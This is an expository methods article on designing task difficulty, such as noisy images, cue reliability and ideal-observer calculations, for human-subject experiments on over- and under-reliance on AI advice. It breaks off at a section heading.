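# Designing task difficulty in human-subject studies of reliance on AI assistance

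## Why experimenters make the task hard

Reliance studies are experiments on how people use advice from an AI system. A participant makes a series of judgements, the system offers advice on them, and the experimenter records whether the participant follows it each time. Before AI, psychologists had long studied how a "judge" makes a decision after hearing from a human "advisor". In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe the AI version, which became popular around 2020, as the same framework with a machine as the advisor.

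Experimenters who study reliance on AI assistance often make their material harder to see or hear, for example by adding grain to photographs, dimming a simulated landscape or adding noise to speech. These studies need participants who have some use for an assistant, and people who can see and hear the material clearly have little.

In a hypothetical experiment, a participant decides whether a noisy picture shows a car or a truck. Next to the picture, an assistant displays a cue, which is the single word "car" or "truck". The assistant may be a working image classifier or a script that imitates one. This example simplifies a real experiment in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, in which Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had online workers sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, including car and truck, with a classifier's suggestions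 in a separate column of the screen.

Experimenters deliberately make some of the cues wrong. If every cue were correct, a participant who carefully checked each one against the picture could give the same answers as one who copied them all without looking. Experimenters can write errors into a scripted assistant or, with a real model, select items so that some of its answers are wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) left their models' answers to reasoning problems unchanged and chose sets of ten problems in which six of the displayed answers were right and four were wrong.

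A few terms recur in all such work.

| Term | Meaning | In the car-or-truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-cue trial | A trial (one picture, one cue, one decision) on which the cue is incorrect | The picture shows a truck and the cue is "car" |
| Cue reliability | The share of trials on which the cue is correct | The cue names the right vehicle on 80 of 100 pictures |
| Unaided accuracy | The share of trials participants get right with no assistant, at the same difficulty | With no cue on the screen, participants name the right vehicle on 75 of 100 equally noisy pictures |
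| Over-reliance | Following the assistant when one should not | The participant can make out a truck but answers "car" because the cue is "car" |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting the assistant when one should follow it | The participant can barely see the picture and insists on "truck" against a correct cue of "car" |

Over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. Older work on automation calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. Both definitions use the word "should", and studies disagree about what it means. Many count any agreement with a wrong cue as over-reliance, but *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) reserves the term for problems that the person would solve better alone.

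Without unaided accuracy, the other numbers in the table are hard to interpret. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants got 34% of a set of art trials right when the AI's advice was misleading, compared with only 51% when they worked unaided. The advice did harm, but participants would have got about half of the trials wrong without it.

### Too easy and too hard

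An easy task creates a ceiling problem, because participants do so well alone that the assistant can barely help them and its errors are easy to spot. Suppose a participant can correctly identify 99 of 100 pictures with almost no noise. An assistant with a cue reliability of 80% can improve that score by at most one picture. On the 20 trials with a wrong cue, the participant plainly sees a truck beside the word "car" and dismisses the cue at once. The experimenter records almost no over-reliance, but doesn't learn how the same person would treat a cue that was hard to check.

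Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers and criticized the use of simple recognition tasks, because people are already good at them and have little to gain from assistance. When an assistant does raise scores on such a task, it may only be compensating for inattentive crowdworkers. Experimenters who choose hard material often give this ceiling as their reason. Cohen and colleagues wanted participants to have a "meaningful reason" to consider what the AI offered. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, halved the light in a drone simulation and lowered the sun so that telling targets from non-targets would be "sufficiently taxing to elicit reliance".

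The floor problem arises when a task is so hard that participants can't tell which cues are wrong. If noise makes a picture unreadable, a participant's own guesses might be right 50 times in 100 while the cue is still right 80 times. Following every cue yields 80 correct answers, and overruling some can only lower the expected score because the participant can't tell which 20 are wrong. The sensible participant therefore follows them all. A study that measures over-reliance as agreement with wrong cues will then report 100% over-reliance, even though the participant did as well as anyone could.

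Guessing also inflates measured overreliance. In a two-choice task, a participant who ignores the assistant and guesses at random will still agree with about half of its wrong suggestions. For this reason, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, instead used mazes with four possible exits, which lowers accidental agreement to 25%.

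Participants at the floor, who perceive nothing in the task, cannot tell good advice from bad if they also know nothing else about when the assistant errs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats advice-taking as a detection problem with two rates: how often a person follows correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. A person's general willingness to take advice moves both rates up or down together, and only an ability to tell good advice from bad can create a gap between them. Such participants can therefore differ only in willingness, which is rarely what the experimenter set out to study. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the human can form their own prediction about each case, on the grounds that reliance is difficult to conceive of otherwise.

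It is easy to make a task so hard by accident that unaided performance approaches the floor. In one of the puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues, students with no assistant solved 24.6% of the items. Cues were correct 60% of the time, so copying every cue would have scored 60%, and the assisted groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Across those groups, participants found the right answer on somewhere between 16% and 38% of the trials with a wrong cue. People who solve a quarter of the puzzles alone could hardly have solved many more of those trials, whatever their attitude to the assistant, so the low rate is weak evidence of heavy over-reliance.

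Reliance can be measured between these two extremes of difficulty. Suppose unaided accuracy is 75%, cue reliability is again 80%, and the participant's mistakes are independent of the assistant's. The participant will disagree with the cue on about 35 of 100 pictures. The cue will be right on about 20 of those and the participant on about 15. A participant who always follows the cue would get about 80 pictures right, and one who never follows it would get about 75. Because some pictures are clearer than others, a participant can beat both scores by overruling the cue on the clear pictures and following it on the unclear ones. At this difficulty, a wrong cue can mislead participants, but a careful participant can also catch it. How far to stay from either extreme depends on what an ideal participant, who weighs the picture and the cue according to probability theory, would do at each level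 of noise.

Studies of reliance depend on disagreements between participants and the AI. In their first experiment, for example, Cohen and colleagues ended each block of puzzles as soon as a participant had disagreed with the AI four times.

### Why degrade what people see or hear

Noise is one of many things that can make a task hard. Experimenters can also choose harder questions, as Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) did in *Adjust for Trust*. They hand-picked 39 challenging but understandable questions from a collection of more than 7,000 school science questions. This works, but the experimenter has to accept the difficulty the questions already have and can't make one exactly ten per cent harder.

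Adding noise to a picture makes it harder to make out without changing its content, which is an advantage over comparing easy questions with hard ones. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues scrambled their photographs at eight strengths, from none to very severe. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reuses noisy pictures from the same line of research at two strengths. Pictures at the same noise level still vary in difficulty, and the ones in the 2025 experiment still went through several rounds of piloting.

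Noisy stimuli are also reproducible, since another laboratory can recreate them with the same files and settings. The experimenter also has the clean original and can use it to confirm whether an indistinct shape is a car.

Participants need only ordinary sight or hearing for tasks such as telling a car from a truck, so they are easier to recruit than specialists such as radiologists. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used lay people or crowdworkers.

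A final reason to degrade the evidence is that the advice can stay clear, so experimenters can vary either one without changing the other. In an image task, they can add noise to the picture and give the advice as a sharp word beside it or as a voice saying "truck" through headphones. In a listening task, they can add noise to the speech and show the advice in an on-screen caption.

Adding noise to pictures makes the task less realistic, since few people judge deliberately degraded pictures at work. Lai and colleagues note that artificial tasks in general suit lay people and give the experimenter control, but that their results may not carry over to real applications. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that their participants used the assistant close to optimally, and suggest that this is partly because people are experts at everyday pictures and know when they cannot make one out. If so,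 studies with noisy pictures may understate over-reliance in fields where people are less able to tell when they don't know the answer.

### When the cue appears

In an answer-first design, the participant answers alone, then sees the cue and may revise. For example, they press "truck", see the word "car", and either switch to "car" or keep their answer. In a cue-first design, the cue appears before or with the picture, such as the word "car" beside a noisy picture, and the participant answers once.

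Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, ran both designs with noisy pictures, calling answer-first "sequential" and cue-first "concurrent", and described the tradeoff between them. In the answer-first design, the experimenter can see the cue's influence by comparing the participant's answers before and after it. In the cue-first design, a participant who presses "car" may have taken the advice or may simply have seen a car, and the experimenter cannot distinguish these without further modelling. But cue-first is closer to many real workplaces, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start to save time.

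Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the clearer answer-first design, in which participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. Four used cue-first, in which the advice appears with the task, and some studies used both. Both designs are still used. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants gave a judgement and a confidence rating before any advice appeared. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they saw a used-car listing together with the AI's assessment of its price.

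*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), summarising earlier experiments, notes that making people think before they see the cue may reduce over-reliance but possibly increase under-reliance. The order also matters for setting difficulty, because an answer-first study measures unaided accuracy on the same trials as reliance, whereas a cue-first study needs separate trials, or separate people, with no assistance to measure it. However, participants in an answer-first study who know that help is coming may not try very hard the first time.

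### The order of decisions

These choices depend on one another, and a designer who makes them in the wrong order can end up with an assistant that is useless or one that nobody could improve on. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tested people on the mazes without the assistant and found them right 83.5% of the time. They then set cue reliability at 80% so that human and assistant would be roughly matched. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also used a pilot to measure how hard each task was before the batches were chosen. Both teams judged each item on six people's answers. That is enough to discard hopeless items but far too few to estimate an item's accuracy precisely, since one person's answer moves the estimate by 17 percentage points.

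A workable order runs as follows.

1. Choose the judgement, the people who will make it and the number of possible answers. The number of answers fixes the score that pure guessing earns, 50% for car or truck.
2. Set the unaided accuracy to aim for, somewhere between guessing and perfection.
3. Choose which channel to degrade and with what kind of noise, and keep a clean channel for the cue.
4. Find the noise level that produces the target accuracy, in a pilot with no assistant. Decide here whether everyone gets the same noise or each participant gets their own level.
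5. Design the cue: its form, its reliability, and which trials will carry the wrong ones.
6. Decide when the cue appears and what participants learn about the assistant. Cohen and colleagues told participants in one experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time; Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no figure, because a stated accuracy affects trust.
7. Compare the finished situation with the real one it stands for, and repair what has drifted too far.
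8. Fix the definition of over-reliance before the first participant arrives, and make sure that the design collects the unaided answers that definition needs.

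## How accurate participants should be without the assistant

The right target for unaided accuracy depends on how reliable the cue is and which mistake the experimenter wants to detect. The experimenter can compare targets by working out what an ideal participant would do at each one. Even an ideal participant follows some wrong cues, and many more as the picture gets noisier.

### What an ideal participant does

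In signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under noise, each look at a noisy picture produces a single number, called the evidence. Positive numbers favor "truck" and negative numbers favor "car". The evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on d'/2 for pictures of trucks and on −d'/2 for pictures of cars. The distance between the two centers, d', is the participant's sensitivity. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the participant can only guess, while at d' = 3 the curves overlap very little. Adding noise to the pictures lowers d'.

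If cars and trucks are equally common, an unaided participant does best by answering "truck" whenever the evidence is above zero. Their accuracy is then Φ(d'/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

Now the word "car" appears beside the picture. A cue with reliability r is right r/(1 − r) times as often as it is wrong, or four times as often when r = 0.8. On its own, the cue makes "car" four times as likely as "truck", so the ideal participant answers "truck" only if the picture favors it by more than four to one.

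On a logarithmic scale, the cue's weight is L = ln(r/(1 − r)), or 1.39 when r = 0.8. With the two bell curves above, evidence of size x favors "truck" by a factor whose logarithm is d'x. The ideal participant therefore overrules the cue "car" when d'x > L, or x > L/d'. The evidence is centered on d'/2 when the cue is wrong and the picture shows a truck, and on −d'/2 when the cue is correct and the picture shows a car. The share of each curve below the cutoff gives the following results, which are the same for the cue "truck".

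- Agreement with a wrong cue: Φ(L/d' − d'/2)
- Agreement with a correct cue: Φ(L/d' + d'/2)
- Aided accuracy: r × Φ(L/d' + d'/2) + (1 − r) × [1 − Φ(L/d' − d'/2)]

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), contains a more general version for aids that miss targets and raise false alarms at different rates. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, trace the idea to a 1985 model by Robinson and Sorkin, in which a person sets a different cutoff after each kind of cue.

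If d' = 2 and r = 0.8, the cutoff is 1.39/2 = 0.69. Evidence from trucks centers on 1, which is 0.31 standard deviations above the cutoff, so 38% of trucks produce evidence below the cutoff. On those trials the ideal participant sees a truck, reads "car" and answers "car". The same calculation at other sensitivities gives this table.

| d' | Unaided accuracy | Agreement with wrong cues if the participant ignores the cue | Ideal agreement with wrong cues | Ideal agreement with correct cues | Ideal aided accuracy |
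|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 15% | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 38% | 95% | 89% |
| 1.68 | 80% | 20% | 49% | 95% | 86% |
| 1.35 | 75% | 25% | 64% | 96% | 84% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 81% | 97% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 99% | over 99% | 80% |

When d' falls from 2 to 1, unaided accuracy drops by 15 percentage points, and even a participant who responds ideally agrees with wrong cues more than twice as often (81% of the time, up from 38%). This happens because noisier pictures less often provide evidence strong enough to outweigh the cue. At d' = 0.5, the cutoff is 2.77 while evidence from trucks centers on 0.25, so only about 6 trucks in 1,000 look enough like trucks to justify overruling a "car" cue.

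Even a participant who is more accurate than the assistant should follow it on unclear pictures, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. A designer who expects a good participant to reject every wrong cue is expecting behavior that would lower the participant's score.

Ideal agreement with wrong cues increases with the cue's reliability. At d' = 2, it rises from 38% to 54% when r increases from 0.8 to 0.9. The table therefore holds only for a cue that is right 80% of the time. A designer using a cue with a different reliability would need to recalculate it, which takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet.

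Bartlett and McCarley's participants judged whether images made of random dots contained more orange or more blue, when the true split was 52 to 48. An aid gave its judgment first, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time. In the first experiment, unaided participants correctly called 82% of the orange images orange and wrongly called 14% of the blue ones orange, which corresponds to a d' of about 2. By the formulas above, an ideal participant with that sensitivity and a simple two-word cue would follow about 62% of the wrong cues and get about 95% of the images right, compared with 93% for someone who copied every cue. Accuracy alone could therefore hardly separate a careful participant from one who never looked at the dots. A block of 100 aided trials also contains only about seven wrong cues, too few to learn much about any one person.

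The calculation assumes that the participant knows how reliable the cue is, knows how well they can see, and loses as much by calling a truck a car as by calling a car a truck. It also assumes that the participant's errors are independent of the assistant's, because otherwise the odds from the picture and the cue can't be multiplied. This last assumption is the most likely to fail in practice.

### When the answer is a number

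Some studies ask for an amount, such as a distance or a price, and the assistant supplies a number. The ideal participant then takes an average of the two estimates and gives each a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ₁² is the variance of the first estimate, meaning how widely it scatters around the truth, and σ₂² is the variance of the second. If a participant's estimates have four times the variance of the assistant's, the participant's estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and the assistant's 0.8. A participant who first estimated 50 and then saw the assistant's estimate of 60 should answer 58. This again assumes that the errors are independent and that neither source is systematically too high or too low.

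Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (*Nature*), showed people doing something very close to this with sight and touch. Four observers judged the height of a raised bar, usually about 55 mm. They saw the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back like a solid object. Because both the sight and the feel were simulated, the experimenters could make the bar look one height and feel another.

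Ernst and Banks degraded only the sight of the bar. Without noise, the dots on the bar stood 3 cm in front of the background. With noise, each dot moved forwards or backwards at random, over a range equal to 67%, 133% or 200% of that 3 cm. They first measured the smallest difference in height that observers could detect with each sense alone. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height by touch, while by sight it was about 4% without noise and about 20% with the most noise.

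Under the inverse-variance rule, these thresholds imply that sight should get about 82% of the weight when the dots are clean and about 15% when they are noisiest. If the bar looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high, an ideal observer would judge it to be about 57 mm with clean dots and about 53 mm with the noisiest ones. As the noise increased, the observers' judgments shifted from sight toward touch by close to the predicted amount. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was present. None of them noticed that the seen and felt heights ever differed.

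Touch plays the role of the assistant here. Its influence on the answer grew several times over because sight got worse, even though the quality of touch never changed. An experimenter who saw only the answers might conclude that noise had made the observers trust touch more.

This experiment is only partly comparable to working with an AI assistant. Its conflicts were small, never more than 11% of the height, and Ernst and Banks suggest that people may ignore one sense when a conflict is large. A wrong label is a large conflict, and a participant has to read it and decide how much to rely on it. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people used a diagnostic aid less than the ideal at every level tested, and fell furthest short when the task was hardest or the aid most reliable. The ideal is therefore useful as a benchmark for judging participants, but it predicts their behavior poorly.

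### How far apart the participant and the assistant can be

In the table for an 80% accurate cue, the ideal participant improves most on the better of the two sources, the cue and their own judgment, when their unaided accuracy is also 80%. Combining the two gives 86% accuracy, six points more than either alone. The gain is less than two points when unaided accuracy is 93% and almost nothing when it is 60%.

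Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found the same pattern across a wide range of sensitivities. They calculated the most a person could gain from an aid that gives only a yes or a no, such as an alarm. When the person and the aid each have a d' of 1, their best combined d' is about 1.3, which raises accuracy from 69% to 74%. With an aid whose d' is 0.5, the same person reaches at most 1.08. With an aid whose d' is 2, they reach at most 2.06, barely more than the aid alone.

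A yes-or-no answer from the aid also leaves out how strong its evidence is. If the aid displayed that strength exactly, the best combined sensitivity would be the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities, which is 1.41 for two sources with a d' of 1. In the dot task, with sensitivities of 2 and 3, this would raise ideal accuracy from about 95% to about 96%.

Meyer and Kuchar also found that when the aid is much weaker than the person, trusting it too much makes the pair score lower than the person would have alone. When the aid is much stronger, trusting it too little makes the pair score lower than the aid. Neither mistake has this effect when the two are about equally good, which helps alarm designers but makes it harder for experimenters to detect misplaced trust from a fall in accuracy.

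How closely participants' accuracy needs to match the assistant's depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out this relationship and tested it on noisy photographs that both people and image classifiers had labeled. A statistical model, rather than people using advice, combined the labels and confidence ratings of two people, two classifiers, or one of each. They examined when a person paired with a classifier would be more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers.

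A person paired with a classifier did better than two people or two classifiers only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the classifier fell within a fairly narrow range. Two people tend to find the same pictures hard, so a second person adds less than one might expect. A classifier finds somewhat different pictures hard, so it can add more than a second person even if it is less accurate. But if the classifier is far less accurate than the person, a second person is the better partner, and if it is far more accurate, two classifiers do better than the mixed pair.

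The width of the band depends on how strongly the underlying scores of people and classifiers are correlated. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a classifier, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two classifiers. With these values, their formulas for a two-choice task imply that a person who is right 84% of the time makes a winning pair with a classifier that is right between about 78% and 92% of the time. If people and classifiers were uncorrelated, the range would be from about 69% to 99%.

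Their test is stricter than most reliance studies need, because an assistant can help even if a second person would have helped more. An ideal participant never does worse by seeing the cue, however large the gap in accuracy. Outside the band, though, the cue can improve performance only a little, so an experiment on joint performance has little to measure.

### When both make the same mistakes

A truck photographed from an odd angle may look like a car to both a person and a classifier. The classifier's wrong cues then appear on the pictures that participants find hardest, so their average unaided accuracy across all pictures overestimates how many wrong cues they could catch.

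Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected human judgments on 3,957 items, including factual questions and records of AI agents that might have behaved unsafely. The most common answer among three people without assistance was right on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of the items that the AI model Sonnet got wrong. Human errors still correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with those of another model, Gemini (0.60). So people had something to contribute, but much less than their overall accuracy suggests.

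Suppose the cue is again right 80% of the time, but the evidence in a picture is half as strong as usual when the cue is wrong and an eighth stronger when it is right, so the average strength over all pictures stays the same. The ideal participant knows about this pattern and uses the best possible cutoff.

| Average d' | Unaided accuracy, shared errors | Ideal agreement with wrong cues, independent errors | Ideal agreement with wrong cues, shared errors | Ideal aided accuracy, independent errors | Ideal aided accuracy, shared errors |
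|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 15% | 26% | 95% | 92% |
| 2 | 83% | 38% | 52% | 89% | 86% |
| 1 | 69% | 81% | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99% | over 99% | 80% | 80% |

At d' = 2 the ideal participant now follows more than half of the wrong cues, and at d' = 3 the assistant's benefit almost disappears. Overall unaided accuracy hardly changes, so a pilot that measured only that average would miss the problem. The assumption is fairly mild. At d' = 2 it makes unaided accuracy 18 points lower on the wrong-cue pictures than on the others, while the figures from Shi and colleagues imply a gap of about 40 points.

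A participant who doesn't realize that the errors are shared does even worse. At d' = 3, someone who uses the cutoff for independent errors scores 91%, slightly below the 92% they would have scored with no assistant. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. People treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it rests partly on evidence they have already used. For people who make this mistake, a weak assistant can be worse than none. In the paper's model, an ideal user gains less from the AI as the overlap in evidence grows and as the user becomes more skilled. If the user and the AI are equally precise and the user already has half of the AI's evidence, the AI adds only a third of the precision it would add with no overlap.

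Shared errors also change how participants can reasonably use the assistant when they don't know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who can see how often an AI agrees with them but is unsure how well it tracks the truth. The forecaster wants a rule for using the AI that cannot leave them worse off. When errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a rule exists as long as the AI is certain to have some minimum connection with the truth. When errors are positively correlated, it exists only if the AI is good enough, or the forecaster's own information noisy enough, to make up for the correlation. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between people and language models in real forecasting data.

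Participants who can see fairly well but don't know how reliable the cue is may therefore have good reason to ignore it. An experimenter who wants to call that under-reliance should tell them how reliable the cue is or let them learn it from feedback.

Scripted assistants avoid most of these complications. If the experimenter chooses the wrong-cue trials at random, the errors are independent of the pictures' difficulty and the first table applies. With a real model, the experimenter should report unaided accuracy in the pilot separately for the items that the model gets wrong. If the pilot has 200 items and the model is 80% accurate, there are only about 40 such items, so each needs more unaided answers than the other items do.

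### Choosing the target

Participants can use an assistant badly by copying every cue or by ignoring every cue. Researchers can tell what kind of study a given task difficulty suits by checking how much accuracy each habit loses compared with ideal use of a cue that is correct 80% of the time. This comparison assumes that errors are independent.

| Unaided accuracy | Points of accuracy lost by copying every cue | Points of accuracy lost by ignoring every cue |
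|---|---|---|
| 93% | 15 | 2 |
| 84% | 9 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 9 |
| 69% | 1 | 12 |
| 60% | 0 | 20 |

For a study of whether people catch the assistant's errors, unaided accuracy should be higher than the cue's reliability. With an 80% cue, 85% to 90% is a sensible range. An ideal participant would then follow between about 23% and 36% of wrong cues, while someone who copied everything would follow all of them, a gap large enough to show over-reliance. Copying would also lower accuracy by 9 to 13 points, so participants who care about their score have a reason to check. Much higher unaided accuracy would bring back the ceiling problem.

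Making an error-catching study harder will increase agreement with wrong cues and make the result look more dramatic. But at an unaided accuracy of 69%, most of that agreement would be good judgment rather than over-reliance, because even the ideal participant follows 81% of wrong cues. Real participants could exceed that by at most 19 points, and copying every cue would lower their accuracy by about one point.

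To detect under-reliance, by contrast, a study needs unaided accuracy well below the cue's reliability. If the cue is correct 80% of the time, unaided accuracy of 65% to 70% works well. At 69%, an ideal participant rejects only about 3% of correct cues, while a participant who ignores the assistant rejects 31%. At 93%, the figures are 2% and 7%, and a study would need very many trials to distinguish the two participants. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the cues were far more accurate than unaided students, so the experiment was better able to detect under-reliance than over-reliance.

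Experimenters have little reason to lower unaided accuracy to 60%, which is already close to the floor. If they want participants to lose more accuracy by ignoring the cue, making the cue more reliable is often better than making the pictures noisier. With unaided accuracy at 80% and a cue that is right 95% of the time, participants who ignore the cue score about 15 percentage points lower than they would by following it, and they can still see what they are looking at. The drawback is that the cue is wrong on only one trial in 20.

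Studies of joint performance test whether a person and an assistant together can do better than either alone. In these studies, unaided accuracy should roughly equal the cue's reliability, because the possible gain is largest when the two are equal. Shi and colleagues applied a similar principle when choosing datasets. They excluded those on which their screening models scored 70% or more, reasoning that a nearly perfect source leaves little for the other to add.

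Even with a perfect match, an ideal participant can gain at most six points from an 80% cue, and real participants will probably gain less. One person's score over 100 trials has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the experimenter will have to pool many participants to detect the gain. Shared errors reduce the possible gain further. In the example above, they cut it at d' = 2 from about five points to between two and three.

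A study that has to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance can use two noise levels, one where participants' unaided accuracy is above the cue's reliability and one where it is below, and compare participants with a separate ideal at each level. A single level at 80% is a compromise that lets researchers observe both mistakes, though neither lowers accuracy much.

All of these targets apply to individual participants. Suppose a group averages 80%, but half of its members score 91% alone and the other half 69%. With a cue that is correct 80% of the time, ideal agreement with wrong cues is about 20% for the more accurate half and 81% for the rest. Participants would then appear to differ greatly in reliance even if they all used the assistant perfectly, which is a strong reason to give each participant their own noise level.

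## Degrading what participants see

Blur, darkness and noise can each lower the same participants' unaided accuracy to a chosen target, such as 75%. But they leave different evidence in the picture, and participants can check a cue only against the evidence that remains.

### Ways to weaken a picture

| Method | What it removes | What remains for checking a cue | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase noise | The alignment of light and dark that forms outlines | Broken outlines and overall texture | A script that prepares the files; almost any screen |
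| Blur | Fine detail | Coarse shape, color and layout | The same, with a fixed picture size |
| Lower contrast or light | Most of the difference between object and background | The whole picture, faintly | A calibrated screen in a controlled room, or a headset; unreliable online |
| Occlusion | Everything behind the cover | Everything else, perfectly clear | Almost any screen |
| Short exposure | Time to look | The memory of a glimpse | A screen with a known refresh rate and software that checks its timing; safest in a laboratory |

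Blur makes some wrong cues much harder to catch than others. If a badly blurred picture shows a car, a participant can still reject the cue "knife" from the overall shape but may be unable to rule out "truck".

Occlusion tends to split pictures into easy ones and impossible ones. A gray square over the cargo bed can make a truck look just like a car, while the same square over a wheel makes no difference. Unaided accuracy of 75% might then mean 100% on half of the pictures and 50% on the other half. Participants would have no reason to weigh the picture against the cue in either half, because they could identify the easy pictures with certainty and would get no useful information from the impossible ones.

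Short exposure leaves the picture intact but removes it almost at once. Experimenters usually show a meaningless pattern straight afterwards to interrupt the visual system, which otherwise goes on processing the picture after it has gone. Timing has to be precise, because on a screen that redraws 60 times a second, a 50-millisecond picture lasts for three redraws, and one late redraw makes it a third longer. Short exposure also prevents a second look. That suits a study of how people weigh advice against a first impression, but a study of whether people bother to check the advice needs a picture that stays on the screen.

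Lower contrast is the hardest of these methods to control online, since participants can undo it by turning up their screens. The screen also limits how far contrast can usefully be lowered, because an ordinary display has 256 shades of gray and a picture reduced to 2% of full contrast uses only about five of them.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) damaged pictures with three kinds of blur and with artificial snow and frost. Each of their 600 online participants labeled 4 undamaged pictures and 12 damaged ones. The researchers had tried 15 kinds of damage on an image classifier and kept the five that lowered its accuracy most. They applied these at maximum severity because human vision copes well with small changes. This suited their purpose of comparing ways to display advice when the advice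 is poor. But the damage that most confuses a classifier may not be what most confuses people, so the study also needed its control group, which labeled the pictures without AI predictions.

An experimenter who uses a real classifier has to decide whether to give it the degraded picture or the original. If the classifier receives the degraded picture, more degradation lowers both participants' unaided accuracy and cue reliability, and the experimenter can't tell which changed people's reliance. If it receives the original, cue reliability stays the same at every level of degradation.

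### Phase noise and ImageNet-16H

Most of the noisy-picture experiments described so far used phase noise. To produce it, a program breaks a picture into a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. Each wave has its own stripe width, direction, strength and position (called its phase). Outlines appear where many waves line up. The program shifts each wave by a random angle between −ω and ω degrees, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of stripes, and then adds the waves back together.

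The waves keep their strength, so the noisy picture has about the same contrast and the same mix of coarse and fine texture as the original. Its outlines break up because the waves no longer line up. At ω = 180, the waves' positions are completely random and the object is no longer visible.

The average correlation between the brightness of the original picture and that of the noisy one is sin(ω)/ω, the average cosine of the random shifts, with ω in radians. The correlation in any one picture can be higher or lower, because a few broad waves carry much of the contrast in a typical photograph and their shifts may be small or large. Two noisy versions of the same photograph at the same noise level can therefore differ in difficulty. Experimenters should save and share the finished files, or at least the random seed, as well as the noise level.

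Steyvers and colleagues used this method to build ImageNet-16H, the picture set they used in their work on combining people and classifiers. They took 1,200 photographs, 75 in each of 16 categories: five animals (such as bears and cats), five vehicles (such as cars and trucks) and six everyday objects (such as knives and ovens). They made a version of each photograph at ω = 80, 95, 110 and 125, which gave 4,800 noisy pictures. 145 people sorted 200 pictures each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Every noisy picture received at least six human answers.

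Five image classifiers labeled the same pictures. Steyvers and colleagues made four versions of each classifier by training it on noisy pictures for different lengths of time, including none, so that some versions were worse than people and some were better. The table shows the accuracy of a statistical combination of one person and one classifier, averaged over the five classifiers.

| Noise level (ω) | Average correlation with the original | Accuracy using labels only | Accuracy using labels, confidence and typical mistakes |
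|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.71 | 90% | 93% |
| 95 | 0.60 | 86% | 91% |
| 110 | 0.49 | 77% | 85% |
| 125 | 0.38 | 64% | 75% |

The labels-only column also gives a rough upper limit on how accurate people were alone. When a person and a classifier disagree and nothing shows which is surer, the best policy is to believe whichever is usually more accurate. The combination is then about as accurate as the better of the two, so people alone can't have scored much higher.

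In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from the two extreme noise levels, 80 and 125, using classifiers briefly trained on noisy pictures. At noise level 80, people were more accurate than the classifiers, which puts unaided human accuracy at about 90%. At 125, most of the classifiers were more accurate than people, which puts unaided human accuracy below about 64%.

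These classifiers are less accurate than participants at 80 but more accurate at 125, which confounds a comparison of reliance between the two levels. Participants who follow more advice at 125 may be responding to the change in who is more accurate.

The correlation with the original falls by about 0.11 at each step, but labels-only accuracy falls by 4 points, then 9, then 13. The effect of a small change in noise depends heavily on the starting level, so linear interpolation between two tested levels is an unreliable way to estimate accuracy at a new one.

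Experimenters can also search the set for suitable trials. At least four of the five classifiers misclassified some noisy pictures of cars, cats and bears that all six people named correctly with high confidence. These errors can serve as real wrong cues that a participant can catch. For some pictures of birds, boats and ovens, at least four classifiers were right but at most one person in six was, so a participant would have to take the correct cue largely on trust.

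### How later studies chose their noise

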